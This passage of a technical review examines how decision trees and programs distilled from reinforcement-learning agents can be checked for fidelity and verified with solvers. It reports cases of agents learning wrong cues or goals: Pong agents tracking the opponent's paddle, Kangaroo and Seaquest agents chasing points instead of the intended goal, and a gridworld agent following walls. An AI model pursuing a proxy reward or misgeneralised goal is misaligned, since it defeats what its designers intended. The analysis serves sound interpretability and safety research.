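It helps to know where a summary disagrees with the agent, and *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports this for a team of drones. Its decision trees matched 97.9 per cent of the networks' actions, which leaves about four mismatches per drone in a 200-step episode. Of these, 68 per cent occurred when at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7 per cent occurred within two cells of another drone.

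The 7 per cent is a share of the disagreements, not an error rate, and amounts to about 0.15 per cent of all states. If the drones spend a tenth of their time that close together, the trees are wrong in 1.5 per cent of those states, rising to about 15 per cent if they spend only a hundredth of their time there.

### Behaviour that never got into the records

All these measures depend on recorded behaviour. If the agent does something in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance that it never does it in $n$ independent episodes is

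$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^n$$

SySLLM's written summaries used 50 episodes per agent. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes is absent from all 50 with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 per cent. The rules for the lava gridworld used 1,500 episodes, and these would miss a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes about 22 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of missing a behaviour altogether:

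| How often it occurs | 50 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 60.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.1% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 86.1% | 36.8% |

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, an inspector needs about $3/p$ episodes for a 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once. That is 300 episodes for a one-in-100 behaviour and 3,000 for a one-in-1,000 behaviour. An inspector who sees no dangerous action in 50 episodes can be 95 per cent confident only that such actions occur in no more than about 6 per cent of episodes.

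Counting steps instead of episodes can make a recording look more thorough than it is. The drone trees learned from 100,000 state-action pairs, but these came from 1,000 episodes, so a behaviour that depends on the drones' starting positions had only 1,000 chances to appear.

A test on held-out data usually won't reveal the behaviour a summary misses. If the test data come from the same runs as the summary, any behaviour missing from those runs is also missing from the test. Even if the summary is built from 50 episodes and tested on 50 fresh ones, there is a 37 per cent chance that neither set contains a behaviour that occurs in one episode in 100. If the behaviour does appear once in the test, it may account for a single step among several thousand, so the fidelity hardly changes.

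The arithmetic also holds only if the recorded episodes resemble those the agent will meet in use. If the warehouse simulator always starts the robot with a full battery and ends the episode before the battery runs low, recording more episodes will not reveal the short cut down the ramp. The inspector would do better to start a few hundred episodes with the battery at 2 per cent. This works whether the summary is a set of rules, a program or text, because the agent can act from any state the simulator can create.

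### Behaviour that gets cut for brevity

Shortening a summary can also remove behaviour that appears in the records. Some cuts are harmless, such as merging neighbouring leaves that give the same action, but further cuts usually change some of the tree's predictions. The drone trees matched 98.3 per cent of actions at a depth of 20, 97.9 per cent at 15, 95.4 per cent at 12 and 91.2 per cent at 10.

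Giving a decision tree better features can improve its match with the agent more than adding tests does. Trees of depth 15 that used the drones' 14 raw measurements matched only 78.2 per cent of actions. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9 per cent at the same depth.

The main algorithm in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts how often the tree uses each node, and tries to remove the least-used ones first. Some rarely used nodes turn out to be crucial for reward, so the algorithm tests the smaller tree after each cut and accepts the cut only if the reward is at least

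$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{previous}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the largest drop in reward allowed in one step, $\Phi$ is the lowest acceptable reward overall, and $\Gamma$ is the original reward minus $\Delta$. If the original tree earns a reward of 200, with $\Delta = 10$ and $\Phi = 160$, the first cut has to leave a reward of at least 190. If it leaves exactly 190, the next has to leave at least 180, and so on down to 160. When a group of cuts fails the test, the algorithm halves the group and tries again, until it isolates the nodes that can't be cut without failing the test.

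This protects rare nodes that have a noticeable effect on average reward. But suppose a branch is used in one episode in 1,000 and changes that episode's score by 100 points. Its average effect is 0.1 points per episode, far below the 10 points allowed. Scores in one of the landing tasks varied by about 95 points between episodes, so reducing the random error in the average to 0.1 points would take roughly 900,000 episodes. The algorithm will almost certainly treat such a branch as useless, even if it describes the robot driving down the forklift ramp.

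On the same task, a version of LunarLander with continuously adjustable engines, reward didn't fall steadily as the tree shrank. The full tree had 1,024 leaves and scored 237. With 116 leaves the score was 138, but with 32 leaves it was 206, or 78 per cent of the network's score. A reader might reasonably prefer the tree with 32 leaves as a controller, but these scores don't measure how much of the network's behaviour it still describes, because the algorithm never checks whether the tree's actions match the network's.

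Rules and text can miss rare behaviour when the method that produces them penalises complexity or uses a template that covers only the most common states.

### Giving more weight to what matters

One remedy is to count mistakes by what they cost. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this for a policy that decides when an overloaded language-model service should lower the quality it gives to different kinds of request. Its authors first calculated the best action in every state, then fitted a tree with the aim of keeping this sum small:

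$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\big[Q(s,\hat\pi(s)) - Q(s,a^*)\big]$$

$\mu(s)$ is how often the system is in state $s$, $Q$ is the expected cost of an action, $\hat\pi(s)$ is the tree's action and $a^*$ is the best action. Unlike VIPER's weights, which depend on the worst action available in a state, this sum depends on the action the tree picks.

In an invented example, the warehouse robot spends half its time choosing between two aisles that are almost equally good, and choosing the wrong one means a loss of 0.05. In one state in 1,000 it has to brake for a person, and failing to brake means a loss of 100. A tree that always picks the wrong aisle adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the sum, while a tree that never brakes adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the braking rule is four times as important. Plain fidelity would make the aisle choice 500 times as important as braking, because it comes up 500 times as often.

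This preserves a rare action that the agent rightly considers important. But like VIPER's weights, it relies on the agent's own estimates, so it doesn't help if the agent never learned that the forklift ramp is dangerous. The inspector can instead choose the weights. If each of the 100 low-battery steps in the earlier table counts 100 times, the summary that misses the ramp has a weighted fidelity of about 50 per cent instead of 99.

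Tests of weighting have mostly measured return. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared small trees distilled with and without VIPER's weights. Their average scores differed by no more than 20 points on pole-balancing, LunarLander and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). This agrees with the earlier finding on INTERPRETER. However, in their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues found that the weighted method did best on Atari games, though from only five repetitions. These results don't show whether weighting preserves the rare behaviour an inspector wants to see.

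### Forty thousand distilled policies

For that comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled existing agents for 16 tasks: eight control exercises, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The 15 kinds of model they used were a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small neural network. Repeating this with different methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies, 35,000 of them for the control exercises and only 400 for Atari.

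Running time and size in bytes were proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person can work through a policy's calculations by hand. Every policy had to be rewritten in plain Python before it was measured. Otherwise, policies of the same type had nearly the same measurements even when one had many times more parameters than another, because the software library masked differences in how much computation they needed.

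Trees ran faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

For each task, Kohler and colleagues took the highest-scoring policy of each type and ran it for another 100 episodes. The type with the best balance of return and simplicity varied by task. It was a small neural network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. Models above a certain level of complexity failed to solve Pong, and they point out that simplicity can help a policy generalise. No type solved Seaquest, which has 180 features compared with Pong's 20. Across all the tasks, the number of features was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

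Running time and size in bytes can be measured without human subjects, but they leave out part of what makes a policy hard for people to read. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while most people find the comparison much easier. Neither measure changes if somebody replaces a clear feature name with an obscure one of the same length. Kohler and colleagues also judged the policies by return, so their results are more relevant to choosing a replacement for the agent than to judging how accurate a surrogate is.

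### Copy the network or train a tree instead?

If a short copy misses so much, a developer could build a small tree directly instead of copying a network. The best small tree for a task may act quite differently from the best network, so a small tree that imitates the network can waste its few tests on details that earn no reward. *SPOT* calls this the "imitation gap". Its method alternates between evaluating the current tree and solving an optimisation problem to find a better one. The method requires a list of all states and the probability of every move between them, so it suits small, fully specified problems.

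SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, learns by trial and error instead. It trains an ordinary decision tree with PPO, an algorithm that developers commonly use to train neural agents. PPO relies on gradients, which show how performance would change if each number in the model changed slightly. This is awkward for a tree, because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect until it suddenly sends some state down the other branch. SYMPOL deals with the problem in five steps:

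1. Start with a full tree of fixed depth, which was seven in the experiments. Give every test a score and a threshold for each feature.
2. To choose an action, use the highest-scoring feature at each test and subtract its threshold from its value. Put the difference $z$ through the logistic function $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and round the result to 0 or 1, so that the answer is a plain no or yes.
3. To improve the tree, calculate the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.
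4. Let PPO adjust all the tests and leaves together, with the help of a separate network that estimates returns. Only the tree chooses actions.
5. After training, delete any test that earlier tests have already settled.

Suppose a test has a threshold of 25 per cent battery, and the battery is at 28. The logistic function gives $S(3) = 0.95$, which rounds to "yes". Its slope there is about 0.045, so the gradient can still move the threshold. At 35 per cent battery the slope is only 0.00005, so the threshold moves mainly in response to states close to it.

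Changing a test near the top of the tree redirects many states at once, which can make training unstable. To counter this, SYMPOL gradually increases the number of steps it collects before each update, ending at 128 times the starting number. The finished trees for five control tasks had about 50 nodes on average, including leaves.

Marton and colleagues argue that distillation loses information, because the developer optimises a network and then reads something else. The table shows average returns on the five tasks, where higher is better:

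| Policy | Pole-balancing | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar, continuous | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |

Cohen's d measures the loss by dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. Here the two averages are the trained model's score during validation and the readable model's score in the final test. Values above 0.8 count as large. The average d was 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for those of depth 8, and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

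SYMPOL's figure is so close to zero partly because opposite results cancel out. It was 0.37 on LunarLander and 0.47 on Pendulum, but −1.04 on MountainCar. None of this is loss from conversion, since SYMPOL trains the same tree that people read. Marton's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, again describes the result as reinforcement learning "without information loss". That is true by construction, but the tree can still perform much worse than a network. On LunarLander, where a score of 200 usually counts as solving the task, the network scored 241 and the SYMPOL tree −57.

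The distilled tree's poor score is a warning about its accuracy, even if the tree is only a surrogate and the network, which scores 241, stays in control. A tree that always chose the network's action would land just as well, so the two must disagree somewhere important. But a few disagreements may be enough to cause a crash. Marton and colleagues report returns rather than the share of matching actions, so we can't tell from their figures whether the tree misses a large part of the network's behaviour or a small part with serious consequences.

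Distilled trees can also land successfully. In the pruning experiments, a tree allowed up to 1,024 leaves scored 233 on LunarLander, and the pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206 on the version with adjustable engines. These experiments used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with SYMPOL's, but they show that distillation doesn't have to cause losses as heavy as those in the table.

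Training a tree directly doesn't always reduce performance. In a gridworld where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL's trees averaged 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the network and 0.46 and 0.80 for the two sizes of distilled tree. Marton and colleagues think trees suit such tasks because the features are categories, such as "lava" or "wall", rather than continuous measurements. In another gridworld, they read a SYMPOL tree and found that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

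The best argument for inspecting a SYMPOL tree is that the reader can be sure of reading the agent's real policy, unlike a reader of a distilled tree. But the SYMPOL tree replaces the network rather than describing it. On LunarLander, an operator would have to choose between a network that lands well but has an incomplete description and a tree that anyone can read in full but that usually fails to land.

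## What can be proved about an agent from its summary?

An inspector can record many episodes and still miss a rare failure. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every possible state. Trees and simple programs suit such proofs because each of their tests is an inequality. A program called a solver can search for numbers that satisfy a whole list of inequalities, or show that there are none.

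### Turning a tree into inequalities

Here is an invented tree for the warehouse robot:

```
if battery < 25:      recharge
elif distance < 40:   work
else:                 recharge
```

Each leaf becomes a set of inequalities and an action. With $b$ for battery and $d$ for distance, they are:

| Inequalities | Action |
|---|---|
| $b < 25$ | recharge |
| $b \ge 25$ and $d < 40$ | work |
| $b \ge 25$ and $d \ge 40$ | recharge |

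To prove a property, the inspector uses the solver to search for a state that breaks it. For example, the earlier requirement was that the robot never works with its battery below 20 per cent. Only one leaf gives "work", so a violation would need $b \ge 25$, $d < 40$ and $b < 20$. No number is both at least 25 and below 20, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the property holds in every state.

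Suppose that driving to the charger uses half a per cent of battery per metre, and that a working robot should always have enough for the trip plus 10 per cent. A violation requires $b \ge 25$, $d < 40$ and $b < 10 + 0.5d$. This time there are solutions, such as $b = 26$ and $d = 38$, where the robot should have 29 per cent but keeps working with 26. Such a state is a counterexample, and an inspector can set it up in the simulator and watch what happens. Raising the tree's first threshold from 25 to 30 fixes the fault, because $10 + 0.5d$ stays below 30 whenever $d$ is below 40.

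Both properties concern a single decision. Whether the robot ever gets stranded also depends on what happens next, so the inspector has to describe the environment in inequalities too. Say that one step of work uses at most 1 per cent of battery and takes the robot at most 2 metres further away. Under the repaired tree, the margin $b - 0.5d$ is above 10 whenever the robot works, and one step of work reduces it by at most 2. On the way to the charger, the margin stays the same, since the battery falls by exactly as much as the rest of the trip requires. A robot that starts with enough charge to get home will therefore always have enough, however long the episode lasts. A condition that survives every step in this way is an inductive invariant. (The robot may still leave the charger as soon as it reaches 30 per cent, which is safe but not very sensible.)

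### Programs, memory and impossible counterexamples

The same method works for the `if` statements in a program. The scheduling program by Hu and colleagues, for example, has only linear tests on five measurements. If a program has memory, the solver needs a separate variable for each remembered value.

Verma and colleagues' steering program uses the car's last five positions. When the car is on the positive side of the centre, a negative output steers it inwards. An inspector might ask whether the program always steers inwards when the car is at least 0.10 out on that side and isn't moving back towards the centre. It doesn't if positions can take any value from −1 to 1. When the last two readings are 0.10 and the three before them are −1, the program outputs +0.043, because the term for accumulated error outweighs the rest.

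A car can't jump across half the track between two readings, so the inspector can rule out the counterexample by requiring neighbouring readings to differ by at most 0.05. The property then holds, and the steering is never above −0.107. However, this condition would hide a real failure if a faulty sensor could produce such a jump.

Programs with loops are harder to verify. A solver can write out a loop for a fixed number of repetitions, but a proof that holds for any number of repetitions needs an invariant, and no method can find one for every program.

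### What VIPER's authors proved

Bastani and colleagues ran four checks of this kind on trees made with VIPER:

| Policy | What they checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Failed, then held after either of two repairs | Under 5 s |
| Pole-balancing, moving right | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | Held | 1.5 s |
| Pole-balancing, linear leaves | The system settles back to rest after a small disturbance | Held | 3.9 s |
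| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | How far the features can change before the action does | 0.5 to 2.8 at five states | Under 2.9 s per state |

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. The proof uses the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen has to return there within 40 steps, after which the same argument applies again. Bastani and colleagues wrote out the ball's motion and the tree's choices for those steps as a formula and gave it to Z3, a widely used solver.

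The tree had played perfectly in test games, but Z3 found a way for it to lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. The researchers tried two repairs, adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there and making the paddle slightly longer, and Z3 proved that the player never loses with either one. The original network did not have this fault, so anyone reading the tree as a surrogate for the network would have wrongly concluded that it did. Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether the network had other faults.

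The pole-balancing proofs are narrower than they sound. The proof that the pole stays up covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, though both had perfect scores because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore had to distil a new tree from a conventional controller for the stability proof. Under an approximation of the physics, this tree provably settles if each of the four measurements starts within 0.03 of zero.

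No equations of motion were available for Atari Pong, so only robustness could be measured. Robustness at a given state is the smallest change in the features that leads to a leaf with a different action. If the repaired warehouse tree chooses "work" at 38 per cent battery and 20 metres, and the smallest change that alters this choice is a battery drop of 8 percentage points, the robustness is 8. A policy that always chooses the same wrong action would be perfectly robust, so robustness alone isn't evidence of safety.

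Bastani and colleagues ran the same test on a neural network using the network solver Reluplex. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues object that such timings are weak evidence about trees and networks themselves, because the two kinds of solver are very different.

### Asking the right questions

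Kohler and colleagues avoided that problem by timing only small neural networks, all with the same solver. For each task they generated 500 random queries, each checking whether the policy ever chooses an action from a given range when the state is in a given range. Their example of a useful query, from LunarLander, checks whether the lander ever pushes itself downwards when it is close to the ground, which could make it crash.

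The reported times cover only queries with the answer "unsatisfiable", since that is the answer an operator hopes for. The time rose steeply with the size of the network, in line with an earlier theoretical result that it grows exponentially. The networks were built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. With 4 units there are at most 16 combinations to consider, and with 32 there can be more than four billion, although solvers can rule out many of them together. For a tree, the solver can check the leaves one by one, so a single-decision query takes about twice as long on a tree with twice as many leaves.

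Random queries are a fair way to measure time, but a safety inspection needs queries that cover all the risks, and Kohler and colleagues call designing these an open problem. A solver can correctly prove that the warehouse robot never works below 20 per cent battery even if the robot drives down the forklift ramp every night. The solver won't check for this unless somebody thinks to write a query about the ramp. Reading the summary can help, since an odd rule may suggest a query that nobody had planned. That only works if the summary is short enough to read, and Kohler and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper on INTERPRETER that VIPER's deep trees are not.

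### Does the proof cover the network?

A proof about a tree is enough if the tree replaces the network as the policy and the model of the environment is accurate. It isn't enough if the tree is only a surrogate, because the network may act differently from the tree in the state that matters.

A high fidelity does give some guarantee. Suppose the tree and the network start from the same state and meet the same chance events. They stay together until the first step on which they choose different actions. If they differ with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the network's own path, the chance of any difference in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, so

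$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the probability of an accident during the episode. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* states this bound for its drones and admits that it is useless there. With 2.1 per cent disagreement over 200 steps, the bound comes to about 4.2, when no probability can exceed 1.

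The calculation can also be run backwards to find how closely the trees must match the networks for the safety guarantee to carry over. The trees' verified collision probability was 0.3 per cent and the permitted maximum was 1 per cent, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements over 200 steps. The trees could therefore differ from the networks at most once in about 28,600 steps, but they differed once in 48. Confirming the lower rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 86,000 independent test states without a mismatch, and the paper's held-out set had 20,000.

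The 0.3 per cent figure is less certain than the word "verified" suggests. The researchers used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. Analysing all five drones together was too complicated, so they analysed each of the ten pairs separately, represented the other drones by statistics from recorded runs, and added up the collision probabilities. Sixteen of the 18 properties held, including all five concerned with safety. In one of the two that failed, the drones captured all three targets in only 43.8 per cent of episodes, below the required 50 per cent.

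To find out whether the results applied to the networks, the team simulated 10,000 episodes:

| Property | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety results for the trees and the networks are close, which makes the trees more credible as a description of the networks. But the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulation and doesn't depend on the trees. According to the paper, this evidence also applies only to drones that start in random positions, not to a swarm that takes off in a tight cluster.

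### Closing the gap

One way to make a proof about a tree also hold for the network is to build a tree that matches the network exactly. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this for small ReLU networks in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. In an invented network, a single unit computes $h = \max(0,\ 20 + d - b)$ and the robot recharges if $h > 5$. The tree first tests whether $20 + d - b$ is above zero. If it isn't, $h$ is zero and the robot works. If it is, the tree tests whether $20 + d - b$ is above 5, and the robot recharges if so and works otherwise. The tree for a larger network tests each unit that can be either on or off, then compares the scores of the actions. The algorithm leaves out branches that no state can reach.

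The solver checks the tree, but the network stays in use, and any proof applies to both. Chang and colleagues found that checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on MountainCar and twice as fast on pole-balancing. They also proved that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer. But these trees are made for solvers, and because their tests may combine every feature, they may be no easier for a person to read than the network.

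Another way is to make the summary cautious. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the states into cells and uses a verification tool to find every action the network might take somewhere in each cell. It then assumes the worst of these actions is possible everywhere in the cell. In the one-unit network, $20 + d - b$ ranges from −10 to 10 in a cell with a battery between 20 and 30 per cent and a distance of up to 10 metres, so both actions are possible. If the cell is split at 25 per cent, $h$ never exceeds 5 in the upper half, so the robot always works there, but both actions are still possible in the lower half.

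The real network can't do worse than the worst case in this summary, so anything guaranteed for the summary also holds for the network. But the summary can overstate the danger. If the dangerous action occurs in one corner of a cell, the method counts it as occurring throughout the cell, and it makes a similar worst-case assumption about where the agent goes next. Smaller cells reduce the overstatement but take longer to analyse.

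Inspectors can also check the network directly, without a summary. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the most mature tools for this check single decisions. Many of them work like the cell calculation above. They pass a range of inputs through the network to compute a range that must contain every output, and split the input range if the result is inconclusive.

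Some newer tools try to map the whole region of states in which a network chooses a forbidden action. For a LunarLander network, one such tool found about 75 per cent of this region in 85 seconds, and a faster one that allows a small error found 77 per cent in 12 seconds. A state outside the mapped region may still be unsafe. For a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate map covering 91 per cent of the region took 13 seconds.

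Proofs about whole episodes remain much harder, and Marzari and colleagues report that researchers don't yet have standard benchmarks for them. A policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still end up in an accident. The survey also lists networks with memory, transformers (the architecture behind language models) and rare events over long periods as open problems. For agents like these, an inspector may be able to prove much only if a readable policy replaces the original.

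### Why a sentence can't be checked

"The robot recharges when its battery is low or the charger is far away" fairly describes the warehouse tree both before and after the repair. If "far" means 40 metres or more, the robot can work without enough charge in reserve when "low" means below 25 per cent, but not when it means below 30. The sentence doesn't give these thresholds, so a solver can't determine from it whether the robot always keeps enough charge in reserve.

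Terra and colleagues derive rules from their template text. Rules of this kind contain numbers, so a solver could check them. A proof about the rules would apply to the agent only if the rules matched the agent's actions closely enough. It would apply to a reader's understanding of the text only if the reader took a word such as "low" to mean the number used in the rules.

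## Which faults have these summaries exposed?

Most published examples come from Atari games and small grid worlds, where anyone can look up what a player should do. The best-documented example is from Pong, a simple version of table tennis.

### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which were trained to play against the game's built-in opponent. A SCoBot receives a list of objects instead of an image. Fixed formulas turn the list into readable features, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small neural network learns to choose actions from these features. VIPER then distils the network into a decision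 tree.

The SCoBots won at Pong by about 17 points on average. But when Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision in one game situation, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball hardly seemed to matter. A player who ignores the ball should lose, so they examined the opponent. Its paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the paddle's position shows roughly where the ball is.

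A random player played for 100,000 frames, and both heights were recorded every tenth frame. Their Pearson correlation was 0.996, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Two rank-based measures, Spearman's and Kendall's, were 0.995 and 0.964.

An agent can play well with information this good. If it estimates the ball's height from the opponent's with a straight line, the typical error, as a fraction of the ball's own spread, is

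$$\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 0.09$$

Vertical positions in the game span 156 pixels. If the ball spends equal time at every height, the standard deviation of its height is about 45 pixels, so the typical error is about 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that centred it on the estimated height would usually hit the ball. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

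They tested the idea on two altered versions of Pong from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play in NoEnemy, which was predictable because anyone reading the tree can see that it needs the opponent's position. More surprisingly, ordinary agents, whose networks receive the screen image, fell just as far.

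The earlier explanations of those pixel-based agents hadn't suggested a problem. They were importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would also watch. This was accurate, because the opponent's paddle did affect these agents' decisions. But a map can't show how an agent uses an object, and a viewer would naturally assume that the agent was looking for a way to hit the ball past its opponent.

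### Two repairs

Delfosse and colleagues trained new SCoBots after removing the opponent from the list of objects, along with some features Pong doesn't require, such as colours. These won by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 before. They couldn't see the opponent, but they beat it with steep shots that it was too slow to reach.

The new agents also played well in NoEnemy, but their inputs don't include the opponent, so they receive the same information whether or not it is visible. Their score in the ordinary game is stronger evidence, because it shows that they didn't need the opponent's position.

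Another remedy came from an experiment meant to make scoring easier to learn. The researchers gave agents extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either.

INTERPRETER, the method that distils agents into short Python programs, allowed a quicker repair. Its Pong program has six conditional tests. Five use the ball, and the other compares the opponent's vertical position, `Enemy.y`, with a fixed number to decide which way to move the paddle. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` and changed nothing else. Without any retraining, the edited program did as well as before in the ordinary game and no longer lost points in LazyEnemy.

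A ranking of features by importance would probably have missed this fault. Kohler and colleagues computed such rankings for small programs, and the top feature for Pong was the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, which looks sensible. The reference to the opponent is easy to see in the program itself because a reader goes through every test, not just the most influential one.

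The edit repairs only the program, so the original network will play as it did before if it stays in control. A pixel-based network has no separate "opponent" input to delete, so its developers would have to change the images or train it against opponents that move differently.

### When two features move together

A tree can test the opponent's height even if the agent follows the ball. Suppose an agent moves up whenever the ball is above its paddle, and can remember the ball's position when the ball briefly disappears from the object list. This happens in 20 of 1,000 recorded steps, and a tree that tests the ball's height gets those 20 wrong. A tree that tests the opponent's height gets only 15 wrong, because the opponent sometimes lags behind the ball. CART, the usual tree-building algorithm, keeps the test with fewer mistakes. The resulting tree has a fidelity of 98.5 per cent but wrongly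 shows the agent following the opponent.

Slightly different records could reverse the counts, and the tree would then test the ball. Recording more games would show which test better predicts the agent's actions in ordinary play, but the better predictor need not be the cue the agent uses. The tree is therefore a hypothesis, and to check it an inspector needs situations where the two cues disagree, such as when the ball is high and the opponent is low.

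LazyEnemy supplies such situations. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The game stores the ball's horizontal speed in one memory cell, and the value is positive when the ball is heading for the agent. While it is positive, the modified game keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stops following the ball. The ball and both paddles stay on the screen, in places where they might appear in a normal game.

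NoEnemy is a cruder test, because the agent has never seen a screen with only one paddle and might play badly on it whatever its network had learned to follow. This matters most for the pixel-based agents. Delfosse and colleagues' tree doesn't describe them, since it came from an agent with different inputs and a different network, so the evidence that they share the fault comes from the altered games. It's reasonable to conclude that they do, because both kinds of agent learned against an opponent that shadows the ball, and both collapsed when they couldn't see that opponent. But two networks can learn to play the same game from different cues.

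The correlation may also be lower than 0.996 in skilled play, because the researchers measured it in games played by a random player. A good player wins points with shots the opponent can't reach, and the two heights differ most at those moments. An inspector who wants to know whether two features are interchangeable to an agent should measure their correlation in that agent's own games.

### Playing for the wrong points

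Reliance on the opponent's paddle is a shortcut to the intended goal. In two other Atari games, the agents pursued something else altogether.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top to rescue her joey from monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. They attributed this to a badly specified reward, since punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing. To correct it, they also rewarded the agent for following the route to the top by moving left or right, depending on the floor, and upwards. SCoBots trained with this added reward completed the level every time.

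Their scores make that diagnosis less certain. The original SCoBots averaged 2,777 points over three training runs, while those that climbed averaged 4,050. If both figures are ordinary game scores, climbing earned more points, though the first group's scores varied widely (standard deviation about 1,330), so the difference may be partly luck. Even so, the original agents may have settled on punching monkeys because a punch earns points immediately, whereas an untrained agent rarely gets far enough up to learn how many points climbing earns. A pixel-based agent scored 13,297 on an older and more predictable version of the game, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it punched or climbed.

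The repair depends on whether punching monkeys or climbing earns the agent more reward. If punching does, the designers have to change the reward permanently, or further training may bring the punching back. If climbing does, the agent may only need help to discover it.

Seaquest has a similar problem. The player steers a submarine, and the manual gives the aim as rescuing as many divers as possible. According to Kohler and colleagues, the game pays for killing enemies but gives nothing for each diver brought to the surface. Both the network and INTERPRETER's program fought sharks and didn't bring back the divers they had collected. The researchers added one line at the top of the program:

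```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

This sends the submarine up whenever a diver's horizontal position is greater than zero, which presumably means a diver is on board. The share of episodes with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

That is a large effect for one line, but a program would count as a success even if it rescued only one diver and then sank, although the goal in the manual is to rescue as many as possible. The new line also takes priority over everything below it, so the submarine will head for the surface with a diver even if a shark is in the way. An inspector should therefore examine the edited program as a new policy.

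Delfosse and colleagues' work on a third game, Skiing, shows why. The skier has to pass between pairs of flags, but the reward arrives only at the end of the run, and the first agents scored worse than random play. The researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent then learned to ski to the gap between the flags and stop there. It skied down the slope properly only after they added a second reward, for speed. Its average score was then −6,530, compared with −23,004 before the changes and −4,336 for a human player.

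### An agent that follows the wall

The clearest example of goal misgeneralisation comes from DistShift, a small grid world in which an agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to train a decision tree directly on this task, and the tree solved it consistently.

The agent sees a 3 by 3 block of squares, and each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square. The researchers read the tree and found that the agent had learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which in practice meant following the wall. Following the wall happens to lead to the corner with the goal. The agent had not learned to find its way round lava or to look for the goal anywhere else.

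Marton and colleagues then put the goal and the lava in random places, and the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree. Neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way. When the researchers retrained the tree on random layouts, it learned to recognise the goal and walk into it, and could solve the random levels.

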